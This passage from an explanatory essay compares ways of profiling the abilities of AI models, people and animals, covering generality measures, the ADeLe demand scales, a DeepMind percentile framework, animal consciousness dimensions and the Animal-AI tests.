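Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to puzzles in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete a series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with regular steps and missed easier ones with a different pattern.

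The results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. In another comparison, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into species. The most capable program was a neural network under one measure of difficulty and a simpler statistical method under another. Choosing a difficulty scale is therefore a bit like choosing weights. The choice is harder when comparing species, because a task such as the two-plate problem is easy for an adult cleaner wrasse and hard for a capuchin.

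Dhar and colleagues adopt the idea but use a different formula for spread. For a system that solves every task up to difficulty $a$ and none beyond it, their formula gives $S^2 = a^3/12$. The original formula is better, because theirs would count such a system as less general after it also learned to solve harder tasks.

### Matching a profile to a task

ADeLe, short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels, rates tasks and models on the same scales in order to predict which tasks a model will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe the method, and the journal *Nature* published a version in 2026. It works like this:

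1. The researchers wrote 18 scales of demand, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.
2. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.
3. Each model answered the questions.
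4. For each scale, the researchers plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on any other scale.
5. They fitted a curve to the results and took the model's ability to be roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. This number doesn't depend on how other models did, so it avoids a weakness of the general factor. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but barely affect its estimated ability.

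Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires an ability of 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest that the model will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program assigned a higher chance of success to the first, on average, about 84% of the time for familiar kinds of task, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%.

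These results show that knowing a task's demands helps, but not that a profile needs 18 entries. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 18 scales give comparably good predictions. A model's average score is the same for every question, so predicting better than that average is not evidence against a single ability combined with a single scale of difficulty. The ADeLe Team maintains that several scales predict substantially better than any single one.

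ADeLe also shows why a chart of benchmark scores may be a poor profile of a model's abilities. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities they measured well, and found no overlap for nine of the benchmarks. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore reflect something other than reasoning.

The 15 models are old, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. The best of them already solved many of the hardest questions, so testing newer models requires a harder set. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build one.

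### Percentiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework that scores AI systems on ten faculties without combining the scores into a total. The faculties include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI systems. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperformed.

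Someone still has to decide how to weight the tests that are combined into each faculty's score. This is a smaller problem than weighting tests of different faculties, because two tests of attention have more in common than a test of attention and a test of social cognition.

Percentiles are also easy to misread. If people's scores follow bell curves and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten faculties, so a system just above the human median on all ten is more unusual than it may sound.

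Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with imaginary systems. They say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities in the profiles.

### Profiles and shared tests for animals

In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed profiles for animal consciousness. They argued that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious, and described five dimensions instead:

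- the richness of perception
- the richness of positive and negative feelings
- the unity of experience at one moment
- the continuity of experience over time
- awareness of oneself as distinct from the world

An octopus, for example, might have rich perception but less unified experience, because much of its nervous system is in its arms. Birch and colleagues also consider each sense separately, since an animal can have sharp sight and a poor sense of smell.

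A profile of intelligence could follow the same plan. A cleaner wrasse would score high on learning which food source to choose first and low on working memory, and nobody would have to average the two scores. The five dimensions wouldn't apply, because an animal might feel a great deal and still be poor at solving problems.

Comparing the profiles of animals and AI models would require tests that both can take. These tests would have to work without language, offer each subject a reward it seeks, and allow for differences in practice and senses. The Animal-AI tests, which began with a competition in 2019, recreate experiments from animal psychology in a simulated arena. An AI agent has to reach green balls that stand for food, sometimes by going around a barrier or remembering where a ball rolled out of sight.

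In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 AI agents. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at detours and finding hidden objects. Both did poorly at using tools. The agents were much weaker than today's AI, so the result may no longer hold. Comparisons with animals are still indirect, because the animals did the original tasks with real objects and food.

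People, animals and AI models can be compared directly on some tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks had to decide which of two objects a distorted picture showed. People and macaques consistently scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, and none of the networks did. But this task tests only one ability, and a full profile would need many such tasks.

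### The costs of a profile

Profiles are harder to read than a single score, and they leave many pairs of systems unranked. If 18 abilities follow bell curves and all correlate at 0.5, one of two randomly chosen systems will lead on all 18 only about 10% of the time. Readers who want a quick answer may average the scores themselves, using unstated weights. Still, a profile keeps information that a single score loses, and anyone can use it to calculate a score for a particular purpose, as the office did.

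The list of abilities in a profile is a choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad human abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones. They kept sight and hearing but left out smell and touch, which a profile of dogs or moles should include.

Researchers also disagree about which abilities are informative. Working memory and speed make up a fifth of the ten-ability score, but Zhou and colleagues think neither is very informative about AI systems. Leaving out both would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 63%, but GPT-4's by only half a percentage point.

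Researchers also disagree about whether tools count as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues see a search tool as a workaround that hides a model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, although they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

Ability profiles don't cover how a system tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks. Burnell and colleagues leave these tendencies to separate tests, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about how to measure them.

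Lists of abilities based on people can also miss abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some mental processes that humans don't. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's ability to take in an entire codebase at once as a substitute for long-term memory, though it is also an ability no person has. Their scores stop at the level of a highly proficient adult, so a model that far exceeds that level in mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that only reaches it.

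ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, and its list of abilities draws on research on both animals and people. But its first version consists entirely of written questions, so it can't be used to test animals.
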